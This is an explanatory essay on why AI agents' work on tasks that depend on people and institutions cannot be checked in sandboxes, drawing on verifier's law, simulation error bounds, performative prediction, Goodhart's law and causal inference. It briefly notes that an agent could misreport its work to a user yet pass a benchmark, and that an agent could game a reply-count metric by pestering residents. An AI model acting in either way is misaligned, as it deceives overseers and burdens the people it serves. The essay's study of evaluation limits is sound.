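# When an AI system's work cannot be checked in a sandbox: tasks whose results depend on people and institutions

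## What a sandboxed check is and which tasks lack one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, query a database or send messages as well as write text. Developers train and evaluate agents largely on tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that they can reset and run again, and where the agent's actions do not affect the outside world. When the agent stops, a program called an executable check inspects the state of the sandbox and returns pass, fail or a score. If developers train the agent on this result instead of a judgement by a person or another model, the result is called a verifiable reward.

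Sandboxed checks work very well for software and mathematics, but badly for a good deal of other work, whose success depends on what people do afterwards or what an institution decides. For example, a city that has an agent remind people about their court dates wants those people to come to court. The agent can send thousands of practice reminders in a sandbox, but no one will come to court because of them.

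### From end state to score

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a typical sandbox in which an agent has to fix a real bug in a real codebase. The agent runs commands inside a container, a sealed software environment with no network connection, and reads their output. After it submits its work, the codebase's own tests determine the reward. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, starts every attempt in a fresh sandbox so that leftovers from one attempt do not affect the next.

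The check can be written as a function $V$ that assigns a score $V(s_T)$, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, where $s_T$ is the state of the environment (its files, records and settings) when the agent stops. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds the consistency condition that $V(s_0) = 0$ and $V(s^*) = 1$, where $s_0$ is the starting state and $s^*$ is a reference state in which the task is complete. An agent can pass by doing nothing if the first equation doesn't hold, and a correct solution can be scored as a failure if the second doesn't.

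A unit test is the simplest case. Suppose the reminder system needs a function that takes a hearing date and returns the date seven days earlier. The test calls the function on several dates and compares the results with known answers. A hearing on 20 May should give 13 May, one on 3 March 2026 should give 24 February, and one on 3 March 2028, a leap year, should give 25 February. A program that only subtracts seven from the day of the month passes the first case and fails the other two. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements this kind of check in under thirty lines of code. The code copies the candidate program and the tests into a temporary directory, runs the tests, and returns 1.0 if they pass and 0.0 if they fail or take longer than three seconds.

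To test an agent, a developer runs it on many such tasks and averages the scores. To train it, the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. In the training loop described in *ReSyn* (2026), the model produces several candidate answers $a_1, \ldots, a_G$ to one question, the check returns a reward $r_i = V(a_i)$ for each, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with reward 1 more likely and answers with reward 0 less likely. The same task and check can serve both purposes. As AI Engineer's *RL environments and simulators* points out, a run used only as a test can supply training data later, once a learning algorithm uses its score.

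Fixed programs appeal to developers as checkers because they have no opinions for the model to exploit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this kind of check with training on human feedback, where a second model learns to predict what people will like and the first model can learn to exploit the second's mistakes. The guide lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as domains with automatic checks, and names one remaining risk, that an incorrect solution may pass. To guard against this, a system described in *Train What You Deploy* (2026) inserts the final test into the sandbox only after the agent has stopped, then deletes it, so the agent can't read the test.

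### What the check needs

$V$ takes only the end state as input, so a fact missing from the end state cannot change the score. The result that matters must therefore lie inside the environment. It must also arrive quickly, because training requires a great many scored attempts, and it must be repeatable after a reset, so that a difference in score reflects the agent and not a change in the problem. Somebody must also be able to express in code a standard of success that the people concerned agree on. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar list in November 2025, saying that the environment has to be "resettable", "efficient" and "rewardable" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025).

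Meeting these conditions takes work even in software. *Train What You Deploy* reports that 6.9% of its 14,601 task environments were found invalid when run before training, most of them because the environment failed a test of its own starting state. For each check, *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, requires that the reference solution pass every test and that an agent that does nothing fail every test. Resetting also matters because environments can change over time, a problem *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) calls staleness. For example, a task on a live website that mentions a particular price may become impossible as soon as the price changes.

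Benchmark developers also drop tasks that lack an agreed standard. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business workflows, each with a single correct end state. Its rules exclude workflows with several defensible resolutions, though in many offices these take up a manager's day. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the verdict depends only on the final records and side effects, so an agent can make the right change, tell the user something false about it, and still pass. This limitation was accepted to keep a language model's variable judgements out of the main score.

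### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the link between checking and training into a general claim in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks are far easier to verify than to solve; a sudoku takes a long time to fill in and almost none to check. Wei argues that the ability to verify solutions amounts to the ability to build a training environment. From this follows "verifier's law": the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei adds a prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task easy to verify:

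1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a system can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The unit test for reminder dates has the first four, as long as its cases cover the awkward dates. It lacks the fifth because a program either passes or fails. Most benchmarks lack it too, but averaging over many examples gives a graded score.

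As evidence for verifier's law, Wei observes that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But the essay also remarks that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens his case, because if hard-to-check tasks seldom become benchmarks, solved benchmarks are little evidence of how well AI does those tasks. The forum post *Benchmarking Real Work* raises the same sampling problem for HCAST, a set of software tasks used to measure agents. The post argues that HCAST has too few "fuzzy" tasks and so might overstate what agents can do on long projects. Verifier's law is a persuasive account of where training signals are plentiful. An agent might still use skills learned on other tasks to do well at one on which nobody could train it directly, though the law does not explain how anyone would find out whether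 it had.

### Expensive to check, or absent from the sandbox

Some tasks take much longer to verify than to propose. Wei's example is a novel diet. Proposing "Eat only bison and broccoli" takes a moment, but finding out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years. The same essay mentions that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A patient fact-checker with a good library could still finish the job, because the documents needed mostly exist already. The diet's results won't exist until people have followed it for some time.

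Tasks like fact-checking are laborious rather than impossible to check, and preparation reduces the labor. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a broad set of test cases saves someone from reading the code line by line. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, expects language models to extend this to ordinary office work, for example by checking that a legal memo's citations are accurate or that a tax return satisfies each rule. If that is right, many tasks that looked uncheckable a few years ago will turn out to have needed only an easier method of checking. But Cunningham's list of things that are laborious to check includes both whether a human-written proof is sound and whether a medical paper "works". Enough skilled reading can settle the question about the proof, but somebody has to treat patients to settle the one about the paper.

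A work product is different from its effect. The work product is what the system produces, such as a letter, a plan or a program. The effect is the difference between what happens when someone uses the work product and what would have happened without it. A letter has almost no effect until someone reads it. Software is unusual because its work product and effect can be closely linked, so a program that computes the right date in the sandbox will generally do so outside it as well.

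*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common the gap is. The study took 17,951 task descriptions from O\*NET, a database of US occupations, and excluded the roughly 44% that require a body. Language models then rated how feasible it would be to build a training environment for each of the remaining 10,045, using eight scales from 1 to 10. Tangibility of the output, meaning that the task leaves a concrete product that someone can grade on its own, averaged 6.6. Ease of verification averaged 5.2 and ease of simulation 5.6, where the lowest simulation scores are for tasks that require "live markets, real humans with genuine stakes". These are model ratings of short descriptions, and a point on one scale may not equal a point on another, but they are consistent with the view that digital work usually leaves something to inspect and less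 often a way to establish that it was right.

A task can score high on the combined index even if no one can check its outcome, because the index gives the eight scales equal weight. A task with the lowest possible score on both verification and simulation and an 8 on the other six scales would score 58 out of 100, above the average of 52 for digital tasks. Few tasks probably look like this, because the scales tend to rise and fall together.

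Developers who build sandboxed tasks tend to leave out those they cannot check, with good reason. In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) screened a large collection of "skills", packaged instructions for agents, for ones they could turn into tests. A skill had to have an observable result with little ambiguity, an environment that a container could reproduce, and a test that could be built with reasonable effort. Skills that depended on personal preference or an open-ended outside world stayed in the catalogue without a test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping tasks without executable checks in "a separate lane", since a weak substitute check would make the evaluation look more complete than it is. The advice is sound, but the pass rate on tasks with checks does not measure how well a system does on tasks without them.

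### The court-date reminders

Suppose a city asks an agent to write and send text reminders to people with upcoming criminal hearings. Someone who misses a hearing may face an arrest warrant and then jail, and the city hopes the reminders will help people avoid both. The agent can use the court calendar, a contact list and a messaging service. In the sandbox, it gets copies of the calendar and contact list filled with invented people, and a dummy messaging service that logs each message without sending it.

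*Learning What to Change* (2026) describes a similar real system, a tutoring agent with sixteen tools, four of them for managing reminders. The sandbox records the state of the workspace before the agent acts, after every tool call and at the end, while a scripted learner answers the agent's questions. A program can use those records to check whether the agent set the right reminder, but not whether a student would then study. Similarly, a program can check some of the city's results from sandbox records, but not others.

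| Result | Where the fact lies | Can a program check it in the sandbox? |
|---|---|---|
| The message gives the right date | Message text and court calendar | Yes |
| It goes to the right recipient | Message log and contact list | Yes, as far as the list is correct |
| It is delivered | Log of the messaging service | Yes, for the dummy service |
| The person appears in court | The courtroom, days or weeks later | No |
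| The court excuses or penalises an absence | A judge's decision | No |
| Fewer people go to jail | Jail records, set against what would have happened without the messages | No |

The fourth result is a human effect, meaning something people do, believe or suffer. The fifth is an institutional effect, meaning something an organisation decides or does. Whether someone is jailed depends on both, since the person has to miss the hearing and a court has to respond.

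A check built from the first three rows could return 1 when every person on the calendar has exactly one message, with the correct date, logged as delivered to the listed number. An agent that writes a plain, friendly note and an agent whose message half the recipients mistake for a scam can both score 1, so training on this check would not favor the first message over the second. Adding simulated residents would produce attendance figures, but these would reflect only how the simulated residents behave.

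*AI Sandboxes* (2026) proposes wording the result of such a test as a claim that a system showed a stated property in a stated sandbox, over the scenarios the testers ran. Under this wording, the result applies to real use only as far as the assumptions connecting the sandbox to real use hold. A perfect score here supports the claim that the agent will send correct messages in the city, provided the real calendar and contact list resemble the copies. It does not support the claim that more people will come to court.

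Once the agent is at work, a program could read the court's attendance records, but the figures would arrive weeks after each message, and nobody could return the city to its earlier state to try a different one. The records would also show only whether a person who received a reminder came to court, not whether that person would have come without it.

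## Why people's responses are hard to compute in advance

The obvious solution is to simulate the residents in the sandbox. A simulated user is a language model told to play the person the tested system deals with, and a few thousand of them could stand in for the people on the court calendar. They would read each message, reply if they had a question, and eventually attend the hearing or miss it. Simulated residents answer in seconds, and a developer can reset them and run the same resident twice, once with a reminder and once without, which is impossible with real people.

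The attendance figures from such a test will match the city's only if simulated residents respond to whatever the agent sends as real ones would. Whether that is feasible depends on how fast small errors add up and whether people keep behaving as they did when the data was collected.

### Errors add up over a conversation

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) shows how accurate a model of an environment must be before an agent's score in the model comes close to its score in the real environment. This result, known as the simulation lemma, is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

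They describe an environment as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each state and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. In a text conversation, the state is everything written so far, the action is the agent's next message, and the person's reply produces the next state. Suppose every reward and every probability in the simulated process lies within $\alpha$ of its true value. Then the agent's expected return over $T$ steps differs between the two processes by at most $\varepsilon$, as long as $\alpha$ is of the order of

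$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G}\right)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of states and $G$ is the largest possible return. The condition applies to every state and action, and it gets stricter as the task gets longer. If the other quantities stay fixed, doubling $T$ cuts the permitted error to a quarter. By Kearns and Singh's count, it also multiplies the number of observations needed of each state by sixteen. A conversation has so many possible states that nobody could meet this condition literally.

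Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a sharper version that is easier to apply. Suppose that at every point in a conversation, simulated and real people diverge with probability at most 2%. After one turn, at least 98% of conversations still match. After two turns at least $0.98^2$ of them do, and after 20 turns at least $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. Success rates can differ only through the conversations that no longer match, so

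$$|p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{real}}| \le 1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33.$$

An agent that succeeds with 80% of simulated people might therefore succeed with as few as 47% of real ones. The divergence per turn would have to stay below about 0.26% to guarantee a gap of no more than 5 percentage points over 20 turns.

The 33 points are an upper bound on the gap, not an estimate of it. Lobel and Parr use an example with only two states to prove that the bound can't be tightened in general. In a conversational version of their example, real people never give up, while simulated people quit with probability 2% at each turn and never return. After 20 turns, all the real people remain but only 67% of the simulated ones do. But many errors do no lasting damage. If a simulated person misreads a date, asks again and gets the right answer, the conversation differs from the real one but still succeeds. The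 actual gap could be close to zero, and only a comparison with real people can measure it.

The bound doubles from 33 to 66 points when a developer trains an agent in the simulator instead of only testing it there. With real people, the agent that does best in simulation can fall up to 66 points short of the best possible agent, because the simulator may overrate the first by up to 33 points and underrate the second by as much.

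The 2% in this example also depends on the available data. People have replied only to messages they were sent, so the data cover some messages well and others not at all. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a version of the lemma for simulators built from records. Its bound has one term for the simulator's error on the kind of behavior in the records, and another for how far the tested agent departs from that behavior. Suppose the city has ten years of responses to one standard reminder. A simulator built on them may be accurate for a small change in the wording, but it has no data on how people respond when an agent starts texting their relatives.

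*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better mathematics won't remove the dependence on the length of the task, and looks for gains in how developers train the simulator.

A plain one-way court reminder is a single turn, so errors in simulating it hardly accumulate, but the simulated result depends entirely on that turn. Whether someone comes to court may depend on a shift at work, a sick child or fear of the judge. None of these appears in the message, and a simulated resident could easily be wrong by much more than 2%.

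### When the system changes the data

People's behavior often depends on the system that the developer wants to test, whereas the lemma treats people as fixed, so that the simulator only has to copy them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank judges that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route recommended as the fastest, which stops being the fastest once many drivers take it.

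Machine learning usually assumes that data come from one fixed distribution $D$. Perdomo and colleagues replace $D$ with $D(\theta)$, the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes that results when an institution uses a rule with parameters $\theta$. Testing a new rule on records collected under the old rule measures how well the new rule fits $D(\theta_{\text{old}})$, but once the new rule is in use, the institution faces $D(\theta_{\text{new}})$. Institutions generally don't know $D(\cdot)$, but they can use a rule and observe the results.

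The usual remedy is to refit the rule on the new data, put it to use, and repeat. Each round computes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the rule fits a data point $Z$. A rule $\theta_{PS}$ is performatively stable if refitting on the data that it has itself produced gives the same rule back:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

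Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a unique stable rule if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data react to the rule, in that changing $\theta$ by an amount $d$ shifts the distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$. The number $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast the loss's slope changes when the rule or the data change. Roughly, people must react weakly enough to the rule that each refit brings it closer to the stable point. If the inequality fails, refitting may never converge.

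Suppose, for example, that the city opens a help desk for people with upcoming hearings and staffs it each week according to a forecast $\theta$ of the number of visitors. More staff means shorter waits, which attract more people, so the average number of visitors is $10 + 0.5\theta$. In the first week the city has no forecast ($\theta = 0$) and 10 people come. The best forecast from these data is 10, which has no average error on the old records. But when the city assigns staff for 10 visitors, 15 come. Repeated refitting gives 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and the forecasts converge to 20, the only value for which $\theta = 10 + 0.5\theta$. With squared error as the loss, $\gamma/\beta$ equals 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the condition holds.

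Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the general form of this case. Write the average outcome as $a + b\theta$, where $a$ is the part that does not depend on the forecast and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. The stable forecast is $a/(1-b)$, and refitting reaches it from any starting point only if $b$ lies between −1 and 1. With $a = 10$, different values of $b$ give very different histories:

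| Feedback $b$ | Forecasts in successive rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| −1 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates forever |
| 1.5 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Grows without limit |

The feedback would be negative if the city published the forecast and people who expected a crowd stayed away. The records from the first week are the same in all four cases. They show an average of 10 visitors and contain no information about $b$, so the city could not use a simulator built on them to determine which row it was in.

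Hardt also shows how to find $b$ from two rounds of refitting, by dividing the second change in the forecast by the first. In the help-desk example, the forecast rises by 10 and then by 5, so $b = 0.5$, and the final value of 20 can be calculated before the forecast reaches it. The method requires data from two real deployments, and it fails if $a$ or $b$ changes in the meantime.

With strong positive feedback, developers can still make the forecasts converge by adding a penalty on large ones. If $b = 1.5$, a suitable penalty makes the forecasts converge to 20. But a forecast of 20 leads to 40 visitors, so the stable forecast is half the actual number.

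Even a stable rule with no penalty may perform poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which repeated refitting converges to the rule with the highest loss, measured on the data each rule produces. Each refit compares rules using only data produced under the current rule, so the comparison leaves out the better data that a different rule would have produced.

### Can forecasts come true anyway?

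People who hear a forecast can make it false, and in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. But in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently find calibrated predictions no matter how people react, even if their reactions jump abruptly from one extreme to another. Calibrated means that among the cases given a 70% chance, about 70% happen. For example, suppose everyone avoids the help desk when the city forecasts that it will be more than half full, and everyone comes when the city forecasts less. No single forecast comes true, but a city that chooses at random between a forecast just above half and one just below it will be right on average.

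This answers Morgenstern, but it helps very little in a sandbox, because the method learns from the outcomes people produce in response to its forecasts. The method's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of these outcomes, so the forecaster needs many real responses and cannot compute the answer beforehand.

Perdomo also proves that a calibrated forecast can be useless. Suppose forecasts of court attendance are entirely self-fulfilling, so that each person's chance of appearing equals the chance the court predicts. Predicting 50% for everyone would then be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't show who will come. If the court instead predicted 100% for everyone, everyone would come, and the forecast would be just as well calibrated. The second forecast would be far more accurate because it would be right about every person, but a city that judged forecasts only by calibration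 would have no reason to prefer it.

### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a closely related problem when they used statistical models of the economy to compare government policies. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that simulations with these models could in principle provide "no useful information" about the effects of alternative policies, even if the models forecast the next few quarters well.

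The models have the form $y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \phi, e_t)$, where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is policy, $e$ is a random shock, and $\phi$ is a set of parameters that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, they change $x$ and hold $\phi$ fixed. But $\phi$ summarizes how households and firms make decisions, and these decisions depend partly on what people expect the government to do. The parameters are therefore a function $\phi(\lambda)$ of the government's policy rule $\lambda$, and they change when the rule changes. The evaluation can be wrong even if economists estimated the old parameters perfectly.

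Lucas's tax example suggests how large the error can be. An investment tax credit lowers the cost of new equipment, so a firm that expects the credit to end soon has an extra reason to buy now. Earlier estimates of the credit's effect, by the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, assumed that firms would regard it as permanent. Using a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that a credit that comes often but never lasts would have about 7 times the effect of a permanent one. A credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect. These numbers come from a simple model, not observed investment, and Lucas expected more realistic delays to reduce them somewhat.

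Something similar could happen with court reminders. Suppose the city's records date from a time when texts were rare and people wrote down their own court dates. Once everyone gets a reliable reminder, some people may stop keeping track, and a text that fails to arrive will then do more harm than before. A simulator fitted to the old records would not predict this, however well it reproduced them.

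The Lucas critique shows that a model's good fit to past data is not enough to justify using it to simulate a new policy, because people may change their behavior in response. That change may still be too small to make the simulation badly wrong. Keynesian economists, whose models were Lucas's main target, tried to test for such changes and doubted that they explained the rise of both inflation and unemployment in the 1970s.

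Lucas also thought that some policies could be evaluated. Economists can hope to compare fixed rules that the public knows, but not strings of improvised decisions, because people's responses become predictable when they and the forecaster understand the rule in the same way. By this reasoning, an agent's flexibility is attractive but makes people's responses to it harder to forecast. A city that texts everyone seven days and one day before a hearing is easier to study than one whose agent invents a new approach every week.

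### People who learn what is measured

The firms in Lucas's example respond to a policy, but other people change their behavior to look good on a measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

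The American psychologist Donald Campbell observed something similar about social statistics. The more heavily officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. His example was school testing, where scores can be a good indicator of what pupils have learned under normal teaching. When raising the scores becomes the purpose of the teaching, they stop being a good indicator and the teaching gets worse.

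Suppose the city finds that people who answer "YES" to a reminder nearly always come to court, and starts judging its agent by the number of "YES" replies. The agent can raise this number by texting people until they reply. Residents soon learn that "YES" makes the messages stop, so the reply no longer predicts attendance well. If the court's budget depends on attendance, clerks may start to record latecomers as present or reschedule hearings that people seem likely to miss. Simulated residents based on the earlier records would still answer "YES" and come to court.

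Perdomo and colleagues simulate this kind of adaptation with a real credit-scoring dataset. Loan applicants can change some of their characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default without changing their actual chance of default. The lender then refits its model and the applicants adjust again. The researchers wrote the formula for how applicants react and chose how difficult it is for them to change. This is a sound way to study refitting, which was the purpose, but a lender who wanted to know how its own customers would react would have to replace that formula with evidence of their behavior.

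Goodhart's law covers only some of the ways a system changes people's behavior. Drivers who jam a recommended route, for example, are trying to get home, not to game a measure. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* warns against treating performative prediction as just a new name for Goodhart's law.

### Where a model of people is good enough

These arguments are much weaker when people's responses are stable, the records contain plenty of responses to very similar actions, and using the system does little to change how people respond. People may still react strongly to each action, such as a reminder, but the relation between the action and the reaction has to stay the same.

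In a good deal of everyday work, people's responses are fairly easy to predict. Customers who ask where a parcel is, move a dental appointment or correct an address want much the same thing whoever answers them. These exchanges take only a few turns, and companies have records of enormous numbers of them. A bakery's forecast of tomorrow's bread sales is another example, because customers never see it and it affects them only if the shelves run empty. Responses to small changes in the wording or layout of a routine notice are also fairly predictable. In all of these cases, simulated people or a statistical model could give useful answers, and a modest check against real responses would catch many of the remaining errors.

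Other tasks fail at least one condition. Fraudsters change their methods when a bank changes its filter, and job applicants rewrite their applications when they learn how an employer screens them. In a long negotiation, each reply depends on all the previous ones, so errors can easily accumulate. Over a year, a tutor changes what a pupil knows and how the pupil studies, and few schools have records of anything similar.

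The effect of an AI system's work also depends on how many people use the system. A quiet road won't stay quiet if the system recommends it to every driver in the city instead of just one. A well-written cover letter helps an applicant less when every other applicant has used the same system. Tests that simulate one person at a time would miss both effects.

A simulator built on past responses would be more useful for some of the city's choices than for others. The city could reasonably use it to compare a reminder sent five days before the hearing with one sent seven days before, if the court had used both intervals for reasons unrelated to who the recipients were. The simulator would poorly predict how people respond to an agent that holds long conversations with them about why they are afraid to come.

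## Why institutional decisions and one-off cases resist testing

Even if a simulator perfectly predicted which residents would miss their hearings, the city would not know how the court would respond to each absence, or whether anyone who attended did so because of a reminder.

Philosophers, statisticians, planners and economists studied problems like these long before anyone tested AI agents. Some of the obstacles they found are matters of principle and remain however much a tester spends. Others are practical, and somebody with enough money, time or access could overcome them.

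### Rulings that only an institution can make

In *Social Ontology*, the philosopher John Searle (2006) calls a fact institutional if it exists only because people collectively accept that something has a status its physical features don't provide. For example, a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill because people treat it as one. Searle writes the rule as "X counts as Y in context C". His dog can see a man carry a ball across a line but not a touchdown, which exists only under the rules of football.

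People can still be right or wrong about institutional facts. Anyone who thinks the bill is worthless is wrong, and a court file reliably shows whether a judge convicted someone. Testing is difficult because of how such facts come about.

Many institutional decisions are made through what Searle (1975), in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, calls declarations. A successful declaration makes its own content true, as when an employer tells someone "You're fired". Apart from a few declarations about language itself, the speaker must hold a particular position in an institution, and the same words from anyone else have no such effect. A language model can write "Your permit is granted" in perfect official prose without giving the applicant a permit. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on designing economic institutions for artificial agents, draws the same distinction between content and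 "institutional force", since a license and a rumor can contain the same information but differ in force.

Judges and umpires make declarations that are both factual claims and rulings. An umpire who calls a runner out may be wrong about what happened on the field, but if the call survives appeal, Searle writes, the runner is out "regardless of the facts in the case". Institutions need rulings like this because the argument has to end before the next step can begin.

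Missed hearings raise much the same problem. One resident arrives at 10:40 for a 9:00 hearing, another is in hospital, and a third has spent the morning in the wrong courtroom. The court decides whether each absence counts as a failure to appear, and any warrant depends on that decision. A sandbox could record everyone's movements perfectly and still lack the court's ruling. A simulated judge might assess the excuses better than the real one does, but its rulings would then be a worse guide to who gets a warrant.

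A sandbox can contain a database with a field for warrants, but an agent that changes that field from "warrant" to "dismissed" has only edited a record, and no court has dismissed anything. The philosopher Barry Smith raised a similar case in *The Construction of Social Reality*, a published exchange with Searle. Searle had once suggested that a blip on a computer disk could be money. Smith replied that the blip only represents money, and invited readers to try buying something with it. By 2006 Searle also distinguished the record from what it represents.

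A sandbox can produce institutional facts that don't require an official's decision. Two programs playing chess in a container can reach a real checkmate because the rules alone determine what counts as one. An institution can also let a program decide. If a city adopts a rule that approves every fence application that passes an automatic check, a developer can run the same check in a sandbox and predict the outcome exactly. The permit itself still depends on the city's rule and on someone applying to the city.

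Where an official must decide, then, no sandbox can make the decision, and this is a limit of principle. Predicting the decision is a matter of cost, since a developer can compare predictions with past rulings. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* gives a useful summary of what a prediction requires:

$$B = \operatorname{Run}(L, C, \Pi, \xi).$$

$B$ is what actually happens, $L$ describes the institution, $C$ covers the capacities of the agents and their environment, $\Pi$ covers the objectives, beliefs and decision rules of the people in the institution's positions, and $\xi$ is outside events. A developer who copies a court's written rules into a sandbox has only part of $L$. Two judges under identical rules can still treat the resident who came at 10:40 differently, because their objectives, beliefs or decision rules ($\Pi$) differ.

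Philosophers dispute how far Searle's account extends. He later made the stronger claim, quoted in a review in The New York Review of Books, that declarations create all institutional facts. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala have tried to reduce rules of the form "X counts as Y" to ordinary rules about how to behave, but Searle rejects this reduction in *Status functions and institutional facts* (2015). The limit on sandboxes holds either way, because even if a warrant is only shorthand for what police officers and jailers should do, the sandbox has no police officers or jailers to do it.

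### The missing counterfactual

The city also wants to know whether the reminders made a difference. For each resident, let $Y(1)$ be the outcome with a reminder and $Y(0)$ the outcome without one, where 1 means that the person comes to court and 0 means that the person doesn't. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The effect of the reminder on that person is

$$Y(1) - Y(0).$$

Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Once the city has sent the text, $Y(0)$ is the counterfactual, and no later observation will reveal it. In a medical example from Stef van Buuren's textbook section *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, a patient called Joyce gets the standard treatment and lives for another four years. With a new kind of surgery she would have died after one, but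 neither she nor her doctors will ever find that out.

This problem almost disappears in a sandbox. Holland's example of a light switch shows why. Most people are sure that flicking the switch turns on the light, although they never see the same moment with the switch both up and down. They assume that the room responds the same way whenever they try, which Holland calls temporal stability, and that an earlier try leaves no lasting trace, which he calls causal transience. Resetting a container is a way to make both assumptions true.

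Neither assumption reliably holds for people. A resident who got a text in May might have saved the court's number by June, so not texting her in June does not show what she would have done in May without a text.

#### Why averages are easier

Holland's way around the problem is to give up on the single person and ask about the average effect. The average of a difference equals the difference between the averages:

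$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)] = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)].$$

The right side requires only two averages, even though the left side seems to require both outcomes for everybody. The city can estimate one average from people who got a reminder and the other from people who didn't.

This works only if the two groups are comparable. Suppose the city texts everyone whose phone number it has. Without a text, 80% of these people would come to court, compared with 60% of the people whose numbers it lacks. If a text raises attendance by 5 points, the city will see 85% in one group and 60% in the other, and may credit its agent with all 25 points, although 20 of them come from the difference between the groups. A randomised trial removes this bias by assigning reminders by chance. The groups then differ only by luck, which matters less as they grow.

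The average can still conceal a great deal about individuals. Suppose a large trial finds that 80% of people with a reminder come to court and 70% of people without one do. The average effect is 10 points. Both of the following populations of 100 people would produce exactly these figures:

| How the person responds | $Y(1)$ | $Y(0)$ | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comes either way | 1 | 1 | 70 | 50 |
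| Comes only with a reminder | 1 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Comes only without a reminder | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Misses the hearing either way | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

In population A, text reminders help 10 people and harm nobody. In population B, they help 30 and harm 20, perhaps because those 20 take the text for a scam and stop trusting anything that seems to come from the court. More data of the same kind would not show which population the city has. If a resident got a text and came to court, the chance that they would have missed court without it is 10 in 80 in population A and 30 in 80 in population B.

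The city could learn more by estimating the effect separately for groups such as younger and older residents. If the estimates differ clearly, the effect isn't the same for everyone. If they agree, a constant effect becomes more plausible, though people within each group may still differ. Holland warns that for someone interested in a particular case, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

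The effect on a single person can't be observed, even in principle. Measuring the average effect is mostly a matter of cost, as long as the city has many similar cases and can randomly assign what each person gets. For institutional effects, there often aren't many similar cases. A city may have thousands of defendants but only one chief judge. If that judge changes the court's policy on missed hearings after seeing the agent's figures, there is no second chief judge in the same position to compare with.

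### One attempt and no final test

Planners also had too few comparable cases in public works and social policy. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that science had developed to handle "tame" problems, whereas the problems of social policy are "wicked". In a tame problem, such as analysing an unknown compound, a chemist knows what an answer would look like and when the work is finished, whereas a planner trying to reduce crime knows neither.

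Wicked problems, as Rittel and Webber describe them, are almost the opposite of tasks that can be checked in a sandbox. They have no stopping rule to show when a solution has been reached, so planners stop when they run out of money or patience. People judge solutions as good or bad instead of true or false, and their judgements differ with their interests and values. There is also "no immediate and no ultimate test" of a solution, because every policy has consequences that spread for years, and a later one may outweigh all the benefits seen so far.

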